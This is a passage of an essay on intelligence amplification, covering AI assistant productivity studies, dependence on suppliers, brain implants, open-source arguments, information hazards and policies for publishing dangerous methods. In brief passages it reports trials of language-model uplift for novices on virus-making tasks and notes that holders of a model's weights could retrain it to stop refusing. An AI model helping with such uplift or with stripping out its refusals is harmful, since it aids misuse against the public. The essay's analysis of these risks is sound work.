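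Anyone with a subscription can use most of the leading AI assistants, but the companies don't publish them openly, so nobody outside can rebuild them. How much power this gives a company depends on how much its assistant adds to what people can do and how well they manage when they lose it.

### How much more people produce

Software developers are the best-studied users. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

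The slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found an interval from just below zero to 42 per cent, so AI may have made no difference. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more striking, and it casts doubt on measuring a group's improvement by asking its members, as Leverage seems to have done.

The tools have improved since. Becker's colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the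 true gain is probably larger than the trial measured.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for checking. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise was a general trend across the company. The study's main estimate, which allows for that trend, is that AI made each developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

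Even 1.46 could be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically conclusive. He and colleagues argue, however, that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The gain was about 44 per cent in newer projects. In older ones it was only 12 per cent, which is not clearly different from zero. This helps explain the slowdown in Becker's trial, where everyone worked on mature projects.

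The company also checked its code less carefully. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent while the total number roughly tripled, so the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

### Why more code leads to only a little more software

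The gains from AI coding tools shrink further on the way to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted every generation of AI tool recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code but published only 30 per cent more releases. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

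Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a single stage of production combines code (x) and human effort (h), that both start at 1, and that they count equally. Then

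output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

For now, this limits the advantage anyone could get by keeping a better coding assistant to themselves. The limit lasts only as long as people do the remaining work, and at He's company people were already handing over the reviewing.

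### Whether people think better

Work done faster with AI can also be less valuable. A researcher might use AI to make an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI they would never have bothered to make it. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers to try to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Becker's trial, though, gives reason to be suspicious of any self-reported gain.

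A better way to find out whether people have improved is to take the assistant away and test them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of the people had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Everyone did three more problems alone, and the people who had used the assistant did worse than those who had not.

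Results seemed to depend on how people had used the assistant. Most had asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. The users chose how to work with it, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group, although the groups had scored similarly on a test at the start.

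In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster and did worse on a quiz afterwards. Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an assistant's work.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to tutor them largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

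All of these people were learning or practising something, so they may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost an ability. Doctors who already have a skill provide a better test of whether people lose it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study in which 19 experienced doctors found bowel growths less often in unassisted examinations after their clinics introduced AI. But the study compared one three-month period with the next, and the patients may have differed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used a similar system and found no significant change in their unassisted work (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

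| Study | Measure, without AI | After using AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fraction problems solved | 71% | 77% (no AI) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz score | 50% | 67% (no AI) |
| Polish doctors | Examinations that found a growth | 22.4% | 28.4% (before AI) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Examinations that found a larger growth | 27.2% | 28.3% (before AI) |
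| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Examinations that found a larger growth | 36.3% | 31.9% (before AI) |

There is fairly good evidence that AI can get in the way of learning, but only weak evidence that it destroys existing skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that the experiments on learners don't establish lasting loss either. None of these studies found that using an assistant made people clearly better at working without one. By the standard that dual n-back failed to meet, AI assistants have so far increased what people can get done without making the people themselves more capable.

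### How dependence gives the supplier power

A customer who has learned less has more to lose when the service ends. Take Bastani's students, and set the students without AI at 100 in both practice and exam. The assisted students scored 148 in practice and 83 in the exam. The assistant added 48 points while they had it, but losing it cost them 65. (The two tests were different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

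In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. A company that keeps prices low to attract customers could therefore make them dependent without intending to.

Some developers are already reluctant to work without AI. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, but some declined because they would have had to do half of the work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

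Suppliers and employers can also see a great deal about how people use AI. A study by He and colleagues used monthly records of how much each developer spent on AI and how much code it wrote for them, and one by Demirer and colleagues used internal data from Microsoft. Both studies measured productivity, but an employer could use such records to find out who was struggling, and a supplier could use them to learn what its customers were working on.

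Competition limits a supplier's power. One company stopped using the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, after most of its developers had moved to another. But its monthly spending on the replacement had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, mostly because people used it more. Switching can protect a customer from one supplier's price rise, but not from every supplier withholding the same ability.

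### A test of misuse by the many

Companies have a good reason to withhold some abilities, because an assistant that helps millions of people will help a few who want to do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In an eight-week trial, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

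Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The language models made no significant difference to any individual task either, although people who had them tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

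This is only partly reassuring, because with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling. If the number of people who try stays the same, a factor of 1.4 would make about 1.4 times as many of them capable of causing harm. That is much less than the tenfold increases in the table based on Persson and Savulescu's argument, though a factor of 2.6 would be harder to dismiss.

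The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of 2026 are much more capable. Hong's participants also used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured roughly how much an unrestricted model could help a beginner at that time, and ordinary customers would presumably have got less help.

Tests on a computer gave much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. Language models evidently help beginners more with answering questions about laboratory work than with doing it. This gap offers less protection against cyberattacks, which an attacker can carry out entirely on a computer.

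### Who gets the strongest models

In September 2026 OpenAI limited access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

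Under tiered access, a supplier gives different people different amounts of the same amplifier. This has a clear advantage over releasing everything at once, because trusted security researchers can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers have the same tool. Tiered access is also easier to adjust than a published method. OpenAI, for example, can add or remove testers or tighten the filters for everybody.

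But it also means that one company chooses who is trustworthy. OpenAI keeps the unrestricted model, so the restriction protects the public from OpenAI's customers but not from OpenAI itself. A company in this position can also use its best model to build the next one while customers work with a weaker version. The feedback loop that Engelbart wanted for his laboratory then runs mainly inside the company, and outsiders may not know how far ahead the company is.

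### What brain implants can do

Brain implants could make people more physically dependent on a supplier, but they don't yet amplify anyone's intelligence. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. The first participant in its trial, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders. Since receiving the implant in January 2024, he has been able to move a computer cursor by intending to move, and has played chess and video games this way.

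Researchers measure this kind of control in bits per second. The participant selects highlighted squares on a grid, and the rate is

log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time in seconds,

where N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a person who made 49 correct selections a minute and no mistakes would score 8 bits per second. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8, while its own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Some of the threads had slipped out of place in the weeks after surgery, and his performance dropped until the company improved its software.

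Other teams have decoded attempted speech. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97 per cent accuracy at roughly 32 words a minute.

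These results are life-changing for people who cannot move or speak. A healthy person would gain nothing from them, because hands and voices are still faster. The implants also carry decisions out of the brain without improving the thinking behind them. tsvibt guessed that a major effect on thinking would need more than a million connections, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's device has.

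Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to go beyond restoring lost abilities. When it announced itself in January 2026, with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI, it described a research programme, not a device, for reaching neurons with ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes. If the research succeeded, OpenAI would have a stake in the connection to the brain as well as in the AI at the other end.

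An implant is much harder to replace than a subscription. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving about 350 people around the world with ageing devices in their eyes and little prospect of repair. Those people lost some crude vision, but someone who relied on an implant to think would have far more to lose, which would give the company leverage over them.

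### The case for open source

One proposed remedy is to support such products only if they are open source, so that anyone can inspect, copy and modify them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the general case in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He discusses genetic enhancement and life extension, but his reasons also apply to AI assistants and implants. Users can check that an open product does what its maker claims. Competitors can supply it more cheaply, and people in poor countries can become producers as well as customers. The maker also can't disable it remotely or leave it useless by going bankrupt, as Second Sight nearly did.

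*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a draft post from the rationalist community, makes a more specific argument about tools that help people work with AI. Its author thinks that better interfaces would greatly increase what a person and a model can do together. While those interfaces stay private, the public underestimates AI, and the debate about its dangers falls behind. The draft puts this as a formula:

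discourse lag = model capability × (amplification with the best interface − amplification with the current one).

If interfaces stay the same and models become twice as capable, the lag doubles. Publishing the best interface removes it.

The author also expects such tools to help AI safety more than AI development, because safety research involves more reading and writing while development involves more coding, for which good tools already exist. This is doubtful if tsvibt is right that long-run progress toward AGI depends on new ideas, which often come from reading and conversation. The author got feedback on an earlier draft from Claude, an AI model, including the objection that people who see how powerful AI is may simply want to build more of it. The author couldn't find a good reply.

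A commenter objected on similar grounds that wide release would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. One strong dangerous project, the commenter argued, could be enough to kill everyone. The commenter preferred to delay public awareness, even though it can't be delayed forever. The author answered that secrecy wouldn't necessarily keep the tools in good hands, but later conceded that a tool should overwhelmingly favour safety research before anyone releases it.

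Open interfaces would free users less than the draft suggests. The author's software sends its requests to a model that somebody else runs, so the model's owner can still watch, charge or cut off the user. To be truly independent, users need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough computing power to run them.

Publishing a model's weights removes the supplier's control over everyone who uses it, including people who want to do harm. OpenAI can limit Astra's cyber capabilities only because customers never have a copy of the model. A user with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody could take the copy back. Hong's evidence suggests that such a model would have given beginners in a biology laboratory only modest help in 2025, but we can infer little from that about how much one would help a skilled hacker in 2026.

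Buterin accepts that some technologies are too dangerous to hand to everyone, and he excludes weapons and superintelligent AI from his general enthusiasm for progress. For technologies that seem safe only under strict control, he suggests considering whether to build them at all, because he doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. The Soviet Union, for instance, ran a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. He adds that a technology can be open without everyone being free to use it. Governments could publish everything about altering the climate and still ban unauthorised attempts, because those are easy to detect.

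A copy of an AI model on a private computer is much harder to detect, so his answer works better for implants. Publishing an implant's design and software would let another company maintain it if the maker failed, but a new user would still need a surgeon.

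## Whether to publish, restrict or withhold a method that works

Vitalik Buterin prefers open source but makes an exception for technologies that are too dangerous to hand to everyone. When a method of intelligence amplification works, the few people who found it usually have to decide whether it falls under that exception, and they have to decide before they know how others will use it.

### How true information can do harm

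*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, since a capable developer may need to know only that something is possible. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, because someone looking for ways to do harm has many to search through.

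Partial secrecy is difficult. A laboratory that announces a training method too powerful to publish reveals the idea even if it withholds the data, and shows every rival that the search is worth funding. Clumsy suppression also attracts interest. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

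Bostrom also separates two dangers that call for different kinds of secrecy. An enemy hazard is the risk that an opponent learns something and becomes stronger, which is what Leverage feared from its "strategic actors". A development hazard is the risk that progress gives people in general a capability with bad consequences, which is closer to what worried Persson and Savulescu. A group can reduce an enemy hazard by keeping its knowledge from one opponent for a few years. To prevent a development hazard, it has to keep that knowledge from everyone, and secrecy fails if someone else makes the same discovery.

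Secrecy may also protect only a limited lead. Suppose a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both countries get more destructive weapons sooner. Similarly, if a group's rivals are always one version behind its secret amplification method, improving the method every year instead of every five years could just give everyone a stronger method sooner. A group that fears misuse may therefore do more good by working slowly than by keeping secrets.

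Bostrom thinks the best response to hazardous information is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge may be much larger. Sometimes information is dangerous because people have only part of it, and the remedy is to release the rest. For instance, publishing warnings about Leverage's techniques would have made the versions that spread by word of mouth safer.

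### Openness and races

Bostrom examines the trade-off between sharing benefits and arming rivals more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He points out that an AI developer can choose separately whether to publish its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals or system of governance, and each choice has different effects.

Openness spreads the benefits of an algorithm at little cost, because one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. It also makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can correct a developer's mistakes, which Bostrom thinks may help safety more than performance. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they are more likely to fool themselves about safety.

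The main drawback of publishing is that it makes the race between AI developers closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the lead. Suppose a developer needs six months to make an otherwise finished AI safe. It could take that time and still be first if it led by a year, but if it led by only a month, it would have to let a less careful competitor go first. A safety measure that makes the AI slower causes the same problem.

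Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about safety techniques is good, and that openness about goals and governance generally is too. Openness about science and source code could increase the risk of extinction if it continues into the last stages of the race.

The argument about benefits applies almost unchanged to amplification by a training method, since copying a manual costs next to nothing. It is weaker for implants and reprogenetics, because most people would still need to pay a clinic. The argument about self-deception also applies, and is probably stronger for amplification than for AI. AI developers can measure their systems' abilities fairly well, whereas people who tried dual n-back or Leverage's training had great difficulty judging whether they had become more capable.

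The argument about a race depends much more on features of AI. Developers can copy a finished AI and run it at once, so the winner might gain a lasting advantage within days. No known amplification method can be spread that quickly. A six-month safety trial adds little to the timeline of an embryo-selection project, however close the competition is, because the children take 20 years to grow up. The race would matter if a method worked quickly on adults and started a feedback loop with k above 1, so that being first gave a growing lead.

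Publishing an amplification method would also, in some cases, equalise people more than publishing an AI algorithm would. Developers with the same algorithm still have unequal computing power, but two people with the same training manual and the same free time have nearly everything they need. Implants would be more like AI, because they require money and access to surgeons, so the people who are already rich and powerful would gain most.

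Having many users doesn't guarantee safety in either AI or intelligence amplification. Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same published code might all share a flaw and so fail to restrain one another. People who learn from the same manual might likewise pick up the same bad habit of reasoning. But they would still differ in upbringing, knowledge and loyalties, so the danger seems smaller than with copied software.

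Bostrom also considers starting open and closing later. Early openness does little harm if the information would have spread before the dangerous stage anyway. But a developer who can close at any time can't credibly promise to share the final result, and that promise was one of the best reasons for openness. An amplification laboratory that publishes its weak methods but reserves the right to withhold a strong one can't credibly make that promise either, so its rivals would have no reason to relax.

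### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often know about the same discovery, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even if everyone is honest and cares only about the common good. The person who publishes is the one with the highest estimate of the value of publishing, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

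Suppose publishing a method has a true value of −1, on some scale of benefit to the world, so nobody should publish it. Each researcher estimates the value with a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if the estimate is above 0. A researcher therefore wrongly publishes if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of N independent researchers publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as in Persson and Savulescu's argument, although here nobody wants to do harm. The second column of the table gives the results, and the other columns show what happens if researchers demand a larger estimated benefit or vote on whether to publish.

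| Researchers | Anyone may publish if the estimate is above 0 | Anyone may publish if the estimate is above 1 | A majority must have estimates above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that the researchers' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same misleading report, they would all make the same error, and the chance of wrongful publication would stay at 16 per cent for any number of researchers. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance with five researchers would be about 41 per cent instead of 58. Colleagues in one laboratory share data, friends and assumptions, so the true risk is probably below the figures in the second column, and a vote among them would give less protection than the last column shows.

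Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for researchers to pool their evidence and try to agree. This is the obvious approach within one laboratory, but a researcher may not know who else has made the discovery, and asking around could reveal it.

Researchers can also correct for the curse on their own. Each should ask what the method is probably worth if everyone else who knows about it has a lower estimate. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if two people can act, and above 1 if four can. The extra caution need not block many good decisions. If publication is truly worth +1, each researcher with a threshold of 1 favours it half the time, but at least one of five favours it 97 per cent of the time.

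The last remedy is to follow a shared rule about who decides, while remaining free to disagree with the decision. A majority vote does well in the model. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would bring the risk back down to 16 per cent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

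### When anyone can veto release

The same logic works in reverse if publication needs everyone's consent. Suppose publishing is truly worth +1, the errors are the same as before, and any of five researchers can block it. The chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58 per cent, rising to 82 per cent with ten researchers. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

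A laboratory that requires unanimous agreement to publish because it takes misuse seriously will withhold many methods it ought to publish. Secrecy will still be unreliable, because it depends on the least cautious member, who can leak a method after losing the argument.

Nobody can withdraw a published method, so a laboratory should lean towards waiting to publish one that might be catastrophic. But it shouldn't wait indefinitely, because if the method is good, people miss its benefits during the delay.

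Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied the consensus in the past may have done more good than harm, which is another reason to be careful about the remedy. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access presumably thought it wrong. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds Galileo, the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of acting already hold people back, and that anyone who wants more caution should point to a specific harm.

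That is a good standard for a secretive laboratory, but these examples are poor guides to whether to publish an amplification method. A commenter noted that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church lacked. Ellsberg and many of his colleagues may have lacked one too. Most of these people also challenged an authority or revealed what it had done, without giving the public a powerful new capability. Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, may be a closer parallel. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

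### General access or a trusted group

People who agree that a method should be released may still disagree about who should have it first. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt argues for general access and holds that the inventor of an effective method has a strong moral reason, though not an absolute duty, to share it immediately.

Keeping the method for a chosen few would also cause so much political conflict that being very selective would be impractical. The people left out would be justified in objecting, and tsvibt thinks a member of society in good standing shouldn't restrict access this way even if it would otherwise be moral. The case for general access is stronger for reprogenetics, because parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease. Society therefore has a legitimate interest in equal access, at least once the expensive early stages are over.

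The political reason seems to be the stronger of the two for a powerful method, because it doesn't require people to share a theory of fairness. Anyone who discovered that a small group had secretly gained 50 IQ points would have reason to fear the group, however kind its members were, and might try to stop it or copy what it had done.

General access also makes tsvibt's wider position harder to defend, as tsvibt intends. Someone who supports amplification as a way to make AI safer has to show that it would help even when careless and selfish people have it too, because they can't promise to give it only to good people.

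The opposing case is that a trusted group could use a head start to make general access safer. If 50 researchers who work on pandemic defences got the method a year before everyone else, they might develop better vaccines or ways of detecting an outbreak, which would protect people from anyone who later misused the method. Bostrom's analysis of AI provides some support, since a leader with time to spare can pause for safety, and an exceptionally altruistic group might lose its focus on the public good if it admitted less conscientious outsiders. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it restricted Astra's cyber capabilities.

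It is difficult to find 50 people who can be trusted with the method. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants would abuse it, and screening catches four-fifths of them without rejecting anybody honest. About 1 per cent of those who pass would still be dangerous, and a group of 50 would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. Members would therefore also need to watch one another's work.

If a method is restricted, someone has to choose who gets it. Founders are likely to choose people who agree with them, as Leverage did when it looked for recruits who could persist against outside opposition. A government might choose its own soldiers and officials. A professional body could nominate people based on their defensive work. A lottery among qualified candidates would stop anyone from filling the group with allies.

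Holding the group to account may be harder than choosing it. Its members would have an interest in extending their privilege. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders, access to classified information "is the chief source of their power", and that they therefore see publication as a threat. Amplification would also make the members better at arguing for an extension, and their overseers might struggle to find the flaw in a clever but self-serving case.

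Some of the overseers could take the treatment to keep up, while others went without it in case it affected judgement. The exclusive period should have a fixed end, and only people outside the group should be able to extend it. The overseers may need to hold some discussions in private. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve that found publishing transcripts of its policy meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. But the overseers could still publish each decision and the reasons for it.

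A trusted group might be worth the conflict it would cause if it had a specific defensive task, a deadline and independent overseers. Otherwise, the public could only hope that the founders had chosen well.

### Restricted publication in biology and at MIRI

Biologists have tried to restrict dangerous publications, with limited success. In 2001 researchers reported an altered mousepox virus that could kill naturally resistant mice, and in 2002 others reported making poliovirus from scratch. Some people thought these papers would help anyone trying to build a biological weapon. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen submissions for information especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, and Bostrom and colleagues say only that it may have helped.

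A much harder case came in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an American government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published the research within about three months. The dispute delayed publication of the details by a few months and drew wide attention to the experiments.

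No working system existed for sending the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them, so the journals had to choose between telling everyone and withholding the results from people who might use them to prepare for a pandemic. Reviewers, editors and colleagues already knew about the work, too. An amplification laboratory that wants an option between publication and secrecy would have to arrange it before it has a method that might need restricting.

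The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made such an arrangement in advance, but made secrecy the default. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that it would share less of its research. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a "specific anticipated safety upside". The policy was meant to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, without creating paperwork for results everybody thought harmless.

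MIRI worked on AI, not amplification, but its rule is relevant because someone had to give a reason to release a result, whereas at most research institutes someone has to give a reason to withhold one. This protects against premature publication, but it also makes it easy to withhold useful work, since a busy researcher can keep a result private by doing nothing.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least produce evidence about the consequences of such a policy, but it has produced very little. In 2020 MIRI's leaders said that the research they started in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. The problems were hard, so secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. But outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation, or whether a critic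 who had seen the work in 2018 could have saved MIRI some time. They are left with the same uncertainty about Leverage's secrecy.

### A hypothetical decision about a training method

Suppose a laboratory of 20 people finds a training method that raises IQ by 15 points after three months of practice. The method costs almost nothing, needs no equipment, and fits in a 200-page manual. No such method exists, and the figures are invented to show how the laboratory might reason.

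The laboratory should first find out whether its method works, which it can do without sharing the manual. An outside team could run a randomised trial with an active control group and reasoning tests that the laboratory had never seen, while the laboratory did the training. Most claims of this kind would fail the test, and there would then be no dangerous method to withhold.

It should then check for a feedback loop. If the trained researchers revise the method and gain another 7.5 points, k is about 0.5, and repeated revisions would bring the total gain to around 30 points. The method would be strong but limited. If the revision instead adds 15 points, k is about 1, and nobody can predict where the gains will stop.

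Suppose the method passes the trial and the second round adds only two or three points. The laboratory has four main options.

| Option | Ease of copying | If someone else rediscovers it | Speed of effect | Defensive value | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can copy it | Nothing changes | Everyone can gain within months | No head start for defenders | Anyone can test and criticise it |
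| Staged release | Each user can pass on the manual | The head start ends | Chosen users gain first | High if the first users work on defences | Depends on who chooses the users |
| Disclosure to an outside body | Only a few more people know it | The body can respond quickly | Nobody new gains until the body decides | The body can warn defenders | Independent, but by a few people |
| Secrecy | Only staff can leak it | A rival may have it without the laboratory knowing | Only the laboratory gains | None for anyone else | None |

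Secrecy is unlikely to last. Suppose 20 people at a laboratory have access to the manual for a method that works. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, there is a 33 per cent chance of a leak in the first year and an 87 per cent chance within five. If other groups also have a 10 per cent yearly chance of finding the method themselves, the laboratory has only about an 8 per cent chance of still being the only group with the method after five years.

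Secrecy wouldn't give the laboratory much power, either. If the method raised its staff's average IQ from 130 to 145, they would reach a level that at least a million people have already reached. They would become better researchers, but could hardly dominate a country. The laboratory could get the same advantage by hiring, without the suspicion that secrecy attracts and without depriving everyone else of the benefit.

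A more serious drawback of full publication is that attackers could benefit before defenders had used their own gain. If everyone took the training, IQs above 145 would become about 17 times as common within three months. But most people wouldn't finish the course at once, and far more of the people newly above 145 would work on medicine or security than on weapons. Whether that is enough depends on whether defenders can stop a single attacker, which the laboratory can't determine on its own.

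A staged release could give defenders a head start, but a training manual is poorly suited to one. With 200 early users, each with the same yearly chance of leaking it, the manual would have an even chance of getting out within about nine weeks. The laboratory would have suffered the political damage of choosing favourites for about two months of exclusive access.

The best first step is therefore to disclose the method to an outside body. The laboratory could give the manual and the trial results to five people with no stake in the project, including experts on biological weapons, computer security and psychological harm. Involving them would raise the chance of a leak in the first year only from 33 to about 40 per cent. They would have six months to look for a specific danger and warn the people who could defend against it. The laboratory would then publish everything, including any side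 effects, unless a majority of the five named a harm serious enough to justify another fixed delay.

The laboratory's members should agree to this procedure before they know the result. If the true value of publication were −1, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 20 members judging independently would think it beneficial. A member who disagreed with the delay could put the case to the five outsiders, which might make a leak less tempting. The deadline protects against wrongly withholding the method, because no single objector could postpone publication for ever.

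A stronger method would call for a different decision. If the second round of training had added another 15 points, the outside body would need much longer to decide, and the laboratory would need to stop further rounds until that body had decided.
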